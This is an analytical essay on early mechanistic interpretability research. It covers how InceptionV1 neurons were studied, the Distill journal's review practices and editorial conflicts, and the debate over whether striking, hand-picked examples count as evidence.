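# Publication incentives and striking examples in early mechanistic interpretability

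## Early circuits research and its basic terms

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by its internal parts and the computations they carry out. Between about 2015 and 2022, researchers at Google, OpenAI and later Anthropic developed much of its vocabulary. They published mostly online, in heavily illustrated articles about particular parts of particular networks. They most often studied InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Its designers chose how it would learn from labelled photographs, but not what its internal parts would learn to detect, which is what the researchers wanted to find out.

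In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that unit 4e:55, deep in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that it detects a shape common to cat faces and car grilles, because images generated to excite it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and no subtler shared property.

The unit is a neuron, which in this setting means a small calculation that takes in many numbers and gives out one. The number it gives out for a particular image is its activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. InceptionV1 arranges its neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies the activations of neurons in the layer before it by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

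activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here the a's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Training sets the w's and b. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. InceptionV1 applies the same neuron at every position in the image, so the link between two neurons is often a small grid of weights, such as five by five, with one weight for each relative position.

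A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head, that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to. Olah and his co-authors also use the word for the neuron or combination itself. A circuit is a small set of features and the weights that connect them, studied as one computation. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 does. A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. Another InceptionV1 neuron fires for dog heads facing either left or right, and Olah and his co-authors count that as one feature with two cases, since both are dog heads.

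Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, a single weight covers 25 possible pairs of meanings, and readers cannot tell from the weight alone which pairs matter. A network can mix features even when it is able to tell them apart. In one circuit that Olah and colleagues traced, a layer contains a neuron for cars alone, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, provided that the features sharing a neuron, such as cars and dogs, seldom appear together.

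### How researchers studied one neuron

A researcher who turned to a new neuron had its number, its weights and no label. The usual way in was a feature visualization, an image produced by optimization so that it activates the chosen neuron strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the recipe. The computer starts from random noise and calculates, for every pixel, which small change would raise the neuron's activation. It makes all those changes at once and repeats the procedure, 2,560 times for most of the images in the article. In symbols, each step replaces the image x with x + η∇a(x), where a(x) is the activation, ∇a(x) is its gradient with respect to the image and η is a small step size. (The published version takes its steps in a transformed image space, which gives cleaner results.)

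Without further constraints, the procedure yields noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron but do not occur in photographs. Researchers addressed this by shifting the image by a few pixels, rotating it by up to five degrees and rescaling it slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes build up. They could also impose stronger constraints, for example with a second network trained to generate realistic images. The results then look much more like photographs, but it becomes unclear how much of the picture comes from the neuron and how much from the constraint. A feature visualization therefore reflects the chosen method as well as the neuron.

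Researchers then collected dataset examples, which are real images that strongly activate the neuron. These show what the neuron responds to in practice, but they can also mislead. If a neuron fires for photographs of dogs on lawns, the examples alone do not show whether it is responding to the dog or the grass. The optimized image helps here because everything in it is there because it raised the activation.

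*Feature Visualization* gives a good example of how the two kinds of evidence can correct each other. For unit 143 in the layer mixed4a, plain optimization produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together, with a penalty for similarity between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. The dataset examples broadly supported this, though they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

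After looking at pictures of what a neuron responds to, researchers examined its weights. Incoming weights show which earlier neurons excite or inhibit it, and where in its field of view they do so. The car neuron in the superposition example is excited by window detectors at the top of its field and wheel detectors at the bottom, matching their positions on a car. Outgoing weights show which later neurons use its output. A weight of 0.3 between unit 12 and unit 80 is meaningless until someone has worked out what the two units respond to. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Chris Olah, who led much of this work, compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code, which can't be read without knowing what the variables hold.

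The researcher then proposed a meaning in words, such as "dog fur" or "car", and looked for images that would contradict it. Descriptions of the neuron 4e:55 show how much this depended on judgement. A 2017 caption listed cats, foxes and cars, while a 2020 article described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Two of the earlier article's three authors also co-wrote the later one. Both descriptions are reasonable readings of a page of pictures, but neither came with a count of how many of the neuron's activations it covered.

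This work was slow because each step could send the researcher back to an earlier one, and understanding a neuron by its weights meant first understanding the neurons it connected to. Olah and colleagues wrote of "thousands of hours" spent on individual neurons. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, so dividing that time evenly would allow no more than about an hour for each. Studying one neuron or family closely therefore left less time for the others.

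The work also produced pictures far more readily than numbers. Optimized images and dataset examples are already pictures, and a five-by-five block of weights can be printed as a coloured square. Measuring the share of a neuron's activations that "dog fur" explains, for example, requires someone to decide whether each of hundreds of images contains dog fur, preferably without knowing how the neuron responded. Anyone who wanted such a number had to make the labels first, because ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which InceptionV1 was trained, has labels for dog breeds but none for fur texture or the fronts of cars.

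### From DeepDream to language models

Researchers inspected neurons by eye before the circuits work began. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this practice through studies of image networks in 2014 and text networks in 2015 and 2016. Researchers in these studies examined neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The survey describes the studies as "largely manual" and their findings as qualitative.

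The pictures reached a wide public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. In it, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as a banana, and a recognizable banana pattern emerged. Doing the same for "dumbbell" produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached, and they guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They also amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected in ordinary photographs, which turned clouds into birds and animals. This technique became known as DeepDream. They made only a modest scientific claim for it, that it gave a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features had become.

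*Feature Visualization* followed in November 2017 and turned the trick into a method for studying single neurons. It appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal launched that year to publish interactive articles. *Zoom In*, published there on 10 March 2020, proposed studying circuits in their own right. It opened the Circuits thread, a series meant to go through InceptionV1 "neuron by neuron". On the thread's front page, Distill called short papers on single circuits or small families of features the "natural unit of publication" for such work, and asked readers to treat the contents as early and exploratory. The thread's articles, which appeared until April 2021, included a taxonomy of the network's first five layers, several studies of neurons that detect curves, and one on neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse detail across an edge.

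By then the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights and similar learned numbers), as Olah told 80,000 Hours, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. In December 2021 he and his new colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, nevertheless moved to language models, starting with tiny ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed models of at most two layers, without the MLP layers that contain a language model's neurons. That left the attention heads, which move information from one word to another. The omission was partly for simplicity and partly because the MLP layers had proved much harder to understand, which Elhage and colleagues called "a major weakness" of the work. The first results on language models therefore explained little about neurons. The work appeared on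 Anthropic's own website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists the Distill series as its starting point.

### Existence claims and prevalence claims

Most works in this line offer either a qualitative demonstration or a case study as evidence. A qualitative demonstration, such as the banana picture of 2015, shows what part of a network does without measuring how well or how often it does so. A case study examines a single unit, family or circuit in detail, using several methods. Olah and colleagues' account of dog heads in InceptionV1 is a short case study. They traced two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, through three layers in which the pathways inhibit each other, to the neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

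Systematic coverage means studying all the units of a network, or a random sample of them, and reporting failures as well as successes. The early work did some of this. *Feature Visualization* has an appendix with a picture for every channel of the network (a channel is one neuron repeated across all positions of the image). Readers can look there for units that make no sense, but the appendix doesn't include an assessment of each one. The thread's taxonomy went further for the first five layers by sorting their neurons into groups.

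The most important distinction for judging this literature is between existence claims, that a thing occurs at least once, and prevalence claims, about how often it occurs. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, and found neurons that respond to a subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The summary of their Distill paper begins "We report the existence of multimodal neurons". One well-documented neuron is enough to make that claim true, however many other neurons in the model are unintelligible. Olah made a prevalence claim when he told 80,000 Hours that about 5 per cent of CLIP's last layer concerns geography. Checking it requires knowing which neurons were counted and the rule for classifying a neuron as "about geography".

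Claims that something exists are easy to confuse with claims that it is common, because the same picture can accompany either. Neuron 4e:55 proves that polysemantic neurons exist. *Zoom In* introduces it with the remark that networks "often" contain such neurons, but one neuron is no evidence of how common they are. The same article makes a much larger claim about prevalence, that in "the typical case" neurons, or at least some combinations of them, are understandable. It supports this claim with the authors' long experience. That experience is some evidence, since few people had looked at as many neurons as they had, but the article gives no tally that an outsider could check.

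The early papers acknowledged limits in their evidence. Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors in four image models as evidence that the same features form in different networks, but they called this evidence "anecdotal" and said it would take further work to learn whether shared features were the rule or the exception. *Feature Visualization* reports that random combinations of neurons often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do, but it gives neither rate. According to the caption, the combinations pictured were "hand-picked for interpretability". Cherry-picking in the full sense means showing the best cases without saying how they were chosen or how common they are. The caption discloses how these were chosen, but a reader still can't tell whether the authors discarded two combinations or two hundred for each one they printed.

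Some later work did measure how common interpretable neurons were. Anthropic's one-line summary of *Softmax Linear Units*, from June 2022, describes a change to a model's design that increases "the fraction of neurons" that seem to match human concepts. Supporting that claim requires a sample of neurons and a rule for scoring them, not just good examples. For most of the period, though, the articles that attracted readers were about a single neuron, a family of neurons or a circuit that had turned out to make sense. The dispute is over whether the field's publishing practices favoured such compelling cases over knowledge of how typical they were.

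## What Distill and its self-published successors rewarded

Before 2017, a researcher who built an interactive explanation of a neural network could publish it on a blog. Many people might read it, but it did little for an academic career, so researchers usually wrote a conventional paper about the same work. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the page that introduced Distill, called these "proxy papers" and criticized them for multiplying the effort and dividing attention.

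Shan Carter and Chris Olah, then both at Google Brain, founded Distill to win academic credit for such work. They launched it on 20 March 2017 with backing from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. On Google's research blog that day, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that many significant contributions did not count as "real academic contributions" because they had no venue. The founders therefore set Distill up as a formal journal. Writing in *Distill* on behalf of its steering committee, Nielsen (2017) explained that it had a serial number and belonged to CrossRef, a registry of scholarly papers, and that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, which would help authors get credit.

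Olah also gave a personal reason on his colah blog (2017). His articles there had more than two million views, yet he felt that the work was somehow illegitimate. He thought his main contribution to research was "knowing how to draw in addition to understanding machine learning". He wanted a recognized role for people who explain others' discoveries, and he put $25,000 towards a prize for such work.

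Distill's origin matters for the later dispute about evidence because its launch articles explained known techniques, such as a method for plotting high-dimensional data. In such articles, an example illustrates something that other work has already established, so the author should pick the clearest one. Interpretability researchers used the same journal to publish new empirical claims, and their examples had to serve as part of the evidence. Choosing those examples for clarity alone weakens the claim.

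The prize rewarded clarity too. Distill announced awards of $10,000 each from a $125,000 endowment, funded by Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and work published elsewhere had an equal chance. In *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy said it contributed $25,000 in the hope of a culture of "deeply and fully understanding how machine learning systems work". The prize can't have been much of an incentive in the early years, because by August 2018 the organizers had 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long, and had not yet made an award, according to the editors' progress report in Distill (2018).

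### What reviewers scored

An editor first took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was a fit, and outside reviewers then took one to three months. Distill handled all reviews as GitHub issues, which it made public once the article appeared. Readers could keep raising objections after publication, and moderators could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author ignored it. Editors could not handle their own papers, so in the early years a member of the steering committee usually stood in. Ian Goodfellow did so for *Feature Visualization*, which Olah had co-written and three anonymous reviewers assessed.

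Reviewers worked from a form, the Distill Reviewer Worksheet. They gave eleven scores from 1 to 5:

| Part of the worksheet | What reviewers scored |
| --- | --- |
| Advancing the dialogue | Significance of the contribution |
| Outstanding communication | Structure; writing style; style of diagrams and interfaces; impact of diagrams, interfaces or new ways of thinking; readability for the difficulty of the topic |
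| Scientific correctness and integrity | Support for the claims; critical evaluation of limitations; ease of replicating or falsifying the results; citation of relevant work; overall intellectual honesty and "scientific hygiene" |

Distill's reviewer worksheet had five scores for communication and five for correctness, and two of the communication scores were for diagrams and interfaces. Few journals would give reviewers that much room to assess visual presentation. The worksheet also covered correctness well, and its section on integrity began with Richard Feynman's description of "utter honesty" in science.

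None of the worksheet's eleven scores concerned how the authors had chosen their examples. A reviewer could have raised the matter under the fairness of the experiments or the limitations, but the worksheet included no prompt to do so. Short articles with a narrow scope were also welcome if the scope was clear, so an article about one well-behaved family of neurons could earn full marks without discussing the rest of the network. That is reasonable when the article claims only that the family exists. But it leaves a gap when the authors go on to suggest that the family is typical, because reviewers had to notice the change of claim themselves.

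The question about replication gave some protection against selective examples. Several articles came with notebooks, web pages on which a reader could rerun the code behind a diagram. By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3 per cent of those who viewed those articles. With working code, a sceptic can try a neuron not shown in the article. But this leaves the sampling to the reader, and a reader who tried twenty neurons and found fifteen baffling had no obvious place to publish the result.

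Articles in the Circuits thread, which included much of the best-known work on InceptionV1, went through a lighter process. Researchers suggested them in a chat channel, and the thread's previous authors decided which to include. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill presented the format as an experiment, somewhere between a Twitter thread, a workshop and a book of essays, and promised critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields.

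Sam Greydanus described Distill's preferences from an author's point of view in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about publishing an article there on how machines learn from rewards. He named "highlighting qualitative results" as one of the journal's two niches, and wrote that a deep learning paper was hard to publish elsewhere without a table showing that its method beat the others. He imagined explaining his results to a professor when writing a conference paper, and to a smart undergraduate when writing for Distill. He also thought that writing for Distill involved conveying a "sense of wonder". He meant all of this as praise, and it fairly describes a journal that filled a real gap. But the audience he described is less likely than a specialist to ask what happened with the neurons an article left out.

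### Editors as authors

The first prominent criticism was about ownership. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson counted 26 authors across ten articles and found that 21 worked for Google and 12 had been editors of the journal. He reached 12 by counting editors once for each article they co-wrote, with six for Olah, five for Carter and one for Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor only two months after his article came out. Anderson also doubted that Distill was independent of Google, which owned its web address, and was tempted to dismiss it as a "corporate vanity journal". The education writer Stephen Downes replied that Anderson wrote for what was largely an advocacy blog for publishers, and that his real problem was that people already took Distill seriously. Neither discussed the quality of the articles'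 evidence.

The editors answered the charge at length only when the journal went on hiatus. In *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2 July 2021), they conceded that a "non-trivial fraction" of articles had come from editors. They explained that few people had both the scientific and the design skills for such work, and that some authors had become editors afterwards. They considered these articles a strength of the journal because each had taken great effort to try out new forms of publication. To avoid the appearance of corruption, they had even held back several editor-written articles that they thought valuable. They also suspected that for every critic there were many silent, happy readers. The readership figures make that plausible, but popularity does not show whether an article's examples were representative, since readers may prefer a well-chosen exception to a dull but typical case.

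Mentoring caused a less visible conflict. The editors spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and prose of some early articles, unpaid and on top of their jobs. In 2018 they estimated the range at 20 to 80 hours per article and dropped mentoring as official policy. An editor who has spent that long on an article is in a poor position to reject it. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward but would have disqualified the editors as independent judges. The editors partly blamed these conflicting duties for burnout among several volunteers.

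The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's original purpose. They now thought that more liberal institutions took good unconventional work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones weren't swayed by a journal's name. In their view, authors mainly lacked the time and the rare mix of skills that the articles needed, and a venue could not supply either. They gave no survey of hiring or promotion to support this impression. If they were right, though, academic credit can't have been the main thing that Distill gave its authors. It could reliably offer them attention. The editors reported over a million unique readers by August 2018 and an average of 23 citations per paper. Authors who want attention probably have more reason to choose a striking example than those who want a hiring committee's approval, and they don't need a journal to get attention.

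### Publishing without a journal

The editors recommended that most authors self-publish on separate websites, because they thought this gave people better incentives. In ordinary peer review, they argued, authors have the most at stake and the least control, while overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments organize the review quickly, and the colleagues concentrate on helping someone they know. The editors granted that journal review can filter out results that don't replicate and push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism. But they doubted that most papers benefited enough to justify it, and wanted reviewers to focus on the controversial and important ones.

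Anthropic's interpretability team followed this advice five months later. On the front page of the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team explained that it would previously have submitted to Distill and was now copying the researcher David Ha, who had simply made websites for his projects. The team kept Distill's interactive style but had no outside editor.

From the start the site mixed finished and unfinished work. Its first batch, in December 2021, contained a long paper, exercises, descriptions of the team's software and some recorded talks. Anthropic asked viewers of its *Transformer Circuit Videos* to treat them like talks on early results at a research group meeting, because errors were "very possible". From May 2023 the team also posted collections of short results called *Circuits Updates*, seventeen of them by November 2025. In the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*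 (2024), the team asked readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". The same notice appeared above Ayonrinde and Lindsey's (2026) *Circuits Updates* post on a technique for reading a model's intermediate concepts. In the notice, the team says it is publishing some of the items because it is unlikely ever to write a paper about them.

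These updates are a real gain because they make small results public. A typical update in Anthropic's index might cover how best to initialize a training method or an attempt to reproduce another group's result. Nobody would have spent a hundred hours illustrating either for Distill, and a conference would probably have rejected both as too minor. The updates come close to what Distill's editors wanted in 2018, when they worried that their own high expectations encouraged authors to hold back early results and looked for ways to fix this.

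The arrangement lacks someone with no stake in the work who can hold it back until the authors show a random sample. At an actual lab meeting, a colleague can interrupt and ask to see the next twenty neurons on the list, and the speaker has to answer. A reader of the website can write to the team or post a comment, but the authors may ignore both. Under the lab-meeting notice, readers are supposed to discount the results as colleagues would, but they don't have a colleague's means of checking them. Friendly reviewers may well ask for a random sample in private, but an informal review leaves no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether they did.

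Public comments sometimes raise the problem of cherry-picking. On the forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy praised a post about features found in an image model, then said that a guessing game included for fun was the only interpretability result that "can't be critiqued as cherry-picked" and advised presenting it as a result. A good referee would have said the same, but Conmy's comment came after publication, was only advice, and depended on a well-informed reader happening to care.

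The loss of Distill is easy to overstate. Its reviewers could demand a random sample, but their instructions didn't tell them to. The reviews of published articles are open, so anyone could check how often reviewers demanded one.

### Why striking cases?

Distill's taste for beautiful examples can't be the whole reason researchers relied on striking examples, because the habit was also common at peer-reviewed conferences, where reviewers did not score diagrams for style. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a method for explaining a model's behaviour. One in three of the 312 supported the method with anecdotal evidence alone, meaning individual examples that look convincing, and one in five tested it with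 users. Nauta and colleagues describe showing "potentially cherry-picked" examples as a common way to evaluate such methods.

The figure of one in three doesn't show whether Distill was better or worse than the conferences, because Nauta and colleagues counted how many papers relied on examples, not how the examples were chosen. By their definition, ten neurons drawn at random and the ten best out of a thousand would both be anecdotal evidence. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched the wider literature and found evidence from human evaluation in only 0.7 per cent of papers, but it didn't cover how examples were selected either. Nobody appears to have gone through Distill's interpretability articles and conference papers from the same years and recorded whether each one explains how its examples were chosen. Distill published few enough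 articles that one person could do its half of the count in a week or two.

A recent audit compares the two kinds of venue on a related question. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten mechanistic interpretability papers from conferences and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. None had a section stating the assumptions under which an experiment, such as switching off part of a network, would show that the part causes a behaviour. The two Anthropic papers and a well-known conference paper all offered a performance measure as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. Of the three, only the conference paper discussed its assumptions, and it did so partly. Ten hand-picked papers, coded by a single person, can't establish a difference between venues. Lin and Liu also had two people code thirty papers, but from titles and abstracts, which could hardly reveal a missing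 section. The audit is at most a hint that conference review alone does not prevent such omissions.

The timing also suggests that the criteria did not create the taste for striking cases. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published their pictures of bananas and dumbbells on a company blog in June 2015, more than a year before Distill's first article appeared in September 2016. The worksheet seems to date from 2018, when Anderson noticed that the editors had put a review form online for comment. *Feature Visualization* had already come out by then. The criteria may well have sustained the taste, and they plainly did nothing to correct it.

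Stronger testimony supports labour as an explanation for the striking examples. Distill warned prospective authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Greydanus estimated that an article took about twice as long as a conference paper, and that its review took twice as long too. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, a retrospective on why the journal had no successor, estimated that each piece needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. Anyone who has to put in that much work will choose a subject that justifies it. A neuron that makes no sense takes as long to illustrate as a curve detector and gives the reader nothing to remember. If labour is the explanation, authors should also publish duller results once publishing takes less work. The *Circuits Updates* fit that prediction, although by then the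 team was also larger and studying different models.

Labour is a weaker explanation for the lack of tallies in the early articles. Software drew the pictures of every channel for the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, and one of its three authors put them together. Showing fifty random neurons in the article itself would have taken little more work. The laborious part would have been deciding whether each neuron made sense, and the authors had no agreed rule for that.

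Nauta and colleagues say that researchers fall back on examples because they have no agreed measure. A team that built an image classifier could report its accuracy on a standard test, but a team that explained one had no such number. This was true at both conferences and Distill, so it is a more likely explanation than the worksheet for their shared habit. But it only partly excuses the habit. Two-thirds of the conference papers in the survey offered something beyond anecdotes, and *Feature Visualization* itself cites Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who had found a way to measure the interpretability of individual units by 2017. Researchers can also print a random sample, which requires no measure, and let readers judge it.

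The remaining possible explanation is the small group of people involved. In 2018 the editors described a "relatively small pool of potential authors and editors", whose social ties made conflicts of interest common. Oderinwale argues that a journal like Distill will mostly attract researchers outside universities, because academics don't have time for work that doesn't help their careers, and Anderson's count of Google employees fits that. In a group this small, a few admired authors can set the style for everyone, and some critics later accused the field of deferring to Olah. But being in a small group doesn't by itself lead people to cherry-pick. The same authors could have made random samples fashionable, and they did set some good examples, such as the appendix of every channel and the caption in which they admitted that the pictures were hand-picked. A small group also can't explain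 what Nauta and colleagues found in 312 papers from across computer science.

The labour and the missing measure therefore look like the main causes, since they explain both why authors wanted a striking case and why so few gave a count with it. How much Distill added is harder to tell, because the journal was never separate from its leading authors. Olah helped make the 2015 pictures, co-founded Distill, co-wrote many of its best-known articles and then moved to the team that built its successor. Both of Distill's founding editors signed that team's job advertisement in April 2024.

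## The case for striking examples as scientific evidence

The researchers who published striking examples thought a young science ought to rest on them, and did not see them as a stopgap for lack of a better measure. Chris Olah argued this twice, in *Zoom In*, written with OpenAI colleagues in 2020, and in a shorter 2024 note with Adam Jermyn of Anthropic.

*Zoom In* borrows its form from cell theory. In 1839 the biologist Theodor Schwann proposed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a separate entity and a building block of organisms, and that new cells form freely, much as crystals do. The first two proposals survive in modern biology, while the last was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought there was value in stating a strong idea that might turn out like Schwann's crystals, and they offered three "deliberately speculative" claims of their own:

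- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer (often just one neuron), and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models trained for different tasks. They called this universality.

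The claims were meant both as hypotheses about networks and as advice on how to look at them. This makes them harder to refute, because someone who finds a network that contradicts a claim can still defend the claim as useful advice.

In 2020 many researchers doubted that networks contained meaningful features beyond the simplest ones. Some suspected that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistakes, and others thought that image networks relied only or mainly on texture. One well-documented detector of dog heads refutes the view that networks detect *only* texture, but it doesn't count against the view that they *mainly* detect texture, which is a claim about how common texture detectors are.

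Some of the examples also surprised the people who found them. Neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other confused the team at first, and nobody had predicted them. This is decent evidence that the researchers weren't just projecting their expectations onto the pictures, since they would then have reported features they expected, such as ears and wheels.

How much a single example can prove depends most on universality. If the same features form in most image networks, researchers can learn something about all of them from a careful study of one neuron in InceptionV1; otherwise, they learn only about InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive without universality, but researchers would then have to pick a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". They wrote that a proper test would require showing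 that the same features form in many models, and then finding the same weights between them. Merely correlated features wouldn't be enough, since a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies fire on many of the same photographs. By their own account, their evidence was still anecdotal, which left universality the least supported of their claims.

### Treating a network like an organism

Olah and colleagues drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, to explain why they did not simply adopt an existing standard of evidence. Kuhn held that science in its normal periods depends on a paradigm, which supplies scientists with puzzles to solve, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. Before a field has a paradigm, its members have no shared beliefs to take for granted. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when each writer felt obliged to rebuild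 the subject from its foundations.

Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, where researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it, or how to judge the results. They noted that researchers struggle to be productive when a field lacks this agreement.

Researchers from neighbouring fields suggested two remedies. Those trained in deep learning wanted a benchmark, a standard test that would score each interpretability method, and those from human-computer interaction wanted experiments with users. Olah and colleagues objected that such standards tend to measure whether a method is useful, whereas they wanted to know whether statements about a network were true. They proposed studying the network as a biologist studies an organism, by making empirical claims about it and trying to falsify them.

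This is hard to do for a whole network, so they proposed to do it for circuits, where anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. For example, the car neuron described earlier responds to windows above and wheels below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on some photograph the window detectors contribute 3 to its total, the wheel detectors contribute 2, and the constant is −4. The total is 1, so the neuron fires. Setting the wheel weights to zero lowers the total to −1, so the neuron should not fire. If it does, the account of the circuit is wrong. For the smallest circuits, such predictions can be proved mathematically.

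I think this is the best answer in *Zoom In* to the complaint that pictures prove nothing, because the picture only has to suggest a claim, which the edit then tests.

Testing a claim about a hand-picked circuit does not address how the circuit was chosen, and even a well-tested claim applies only to that circuit. Olah and colleagues accepted that such claims are much smaller in scope than claims about a model's behaviour, but they hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break the large claims down into small ones.

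Understanding the parts of a system does not guarantee understanding the whole. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule, anyone can work out what one square will do next from its neighbours. But to learn what the grid will look like after a million steps, one generally has to run the game. Trained networks may be easier to understand because they have learned from a world full of regularities such as wheels and faces. This is a reason for hope, but it doesn't prove that they are easier.

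*Zoom In* ends with the history of the microscope, which by its account languished as a scientific tool for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Olah and colleagues sensed some anxiety among interpretability researchers that others found their work too qualitative to be scientific. They replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result.

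### What a single number can hide

Olah and Jermyn defended qualitative evidence again in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note that Anthropic published on 8 March 2024. By then researchers had begun to score features automatically, and the note is largely about what such scores can miss. Olah and Jermyn wanted researchers to treat qualitative results as "first class citizens" and keep returning to them to avoid fooling themselves, though they did not oppose measurement.

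Their opening example is Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The sets have almost exactly the same averages, spread and correlation (about 0.82), but they look nothing alike on a graph. The first is a loose cloud around a rising line, the second is a smooth arch, and the third is a straight line with one point out of place. In the fourth, all the points but one form a vertical column, and the remaining point produces the whole correlation.

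The same thing can happen with neurons. Suppose the description "dog fur" fits 80 per cent of the images that strongly excite a neuron. The other 20 per cent might be assorted near misses, such as the spoon that looked like fur. Or they might all be car grilles, in which case the neuron is polysemantic and the description is seriously incomplete. The score is 80 per cent either way, but looking through the images for a few minutes would show which is the case.

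Anscombe's quartet is an argument for looking at all the data, and its graphs show every point. A picture of one chosen neuron leaves out nearly all of the data. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which has a picture for every channel, follows Anscombe's lesson better than any hand-picked figure does.

Olah and Jermyn also argued that a single number is most useful when scientists already know which explanations to consider. A gravitational-wave experiment can test general relativity against a named rival because physicists can find a quantity on which the two theories differ. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and a measurement designed to choose among the listed sources would not have revealed it. In interpretability, even the idea that models have "features" is open to dispute. So researchers must first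 find out which hypotheses to consider, and a rich picture gives them more information for doing that than a score.

This is a persuasive account of how to get ideas, and even strict critics accept it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for interpretability findings to come with statistical tests and stated uncertainty, but it exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The disagreement is over when exploration ends. A researcher who prints an odd neuron and asks what it might be is still exploring, but a claim that the typical neuron is understandable is a result, and the exemption doesn't cover it.

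In their note, Olah and Jermyn criticised false rigour most harshly. They described papers in which researchers define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and measure it carefully. They called this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for work that has the outward forms of science but lacks something essential. Error bars show only how precisely the metric was measured, so a metric with small error bars may still not track the property. Olah and Jermyn gave an example from their own team, in which the numbers for a new training method looked promising until somebody inspected the features.

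They suggested that researchers keep using such numbers partly because numbers are easy to defend. Every reviewer is familiar with line plots, and a researcher who uses one is "in the very worst case still doing science". Richer data needs custom displays, much as early chemistry needed custom glassware, which chemists often made themselves. On this view, the elaborate diagrams in Distill were research tools as much as decoration.

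### The signal of structure

If numbers are unreliable, researchers need another way to tell a real finding from an accident. Olah and Jermyn proposed what they called the signal of structure. They defined it as any structure in what a researcher observes "which cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source". Such structure must reflect something in the object of study, even if nobody yet understands what.

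They compared the signal of structure to statistical significance. A significance test starts from a particular hypothesis, preferably written down in advance, and checks whether the data are too surprising to be chance. With the signal of structure, the researcher notices a pattern that nobody predicted and rules out noise and artifacts because the pattern is far too intricate for either to explain.

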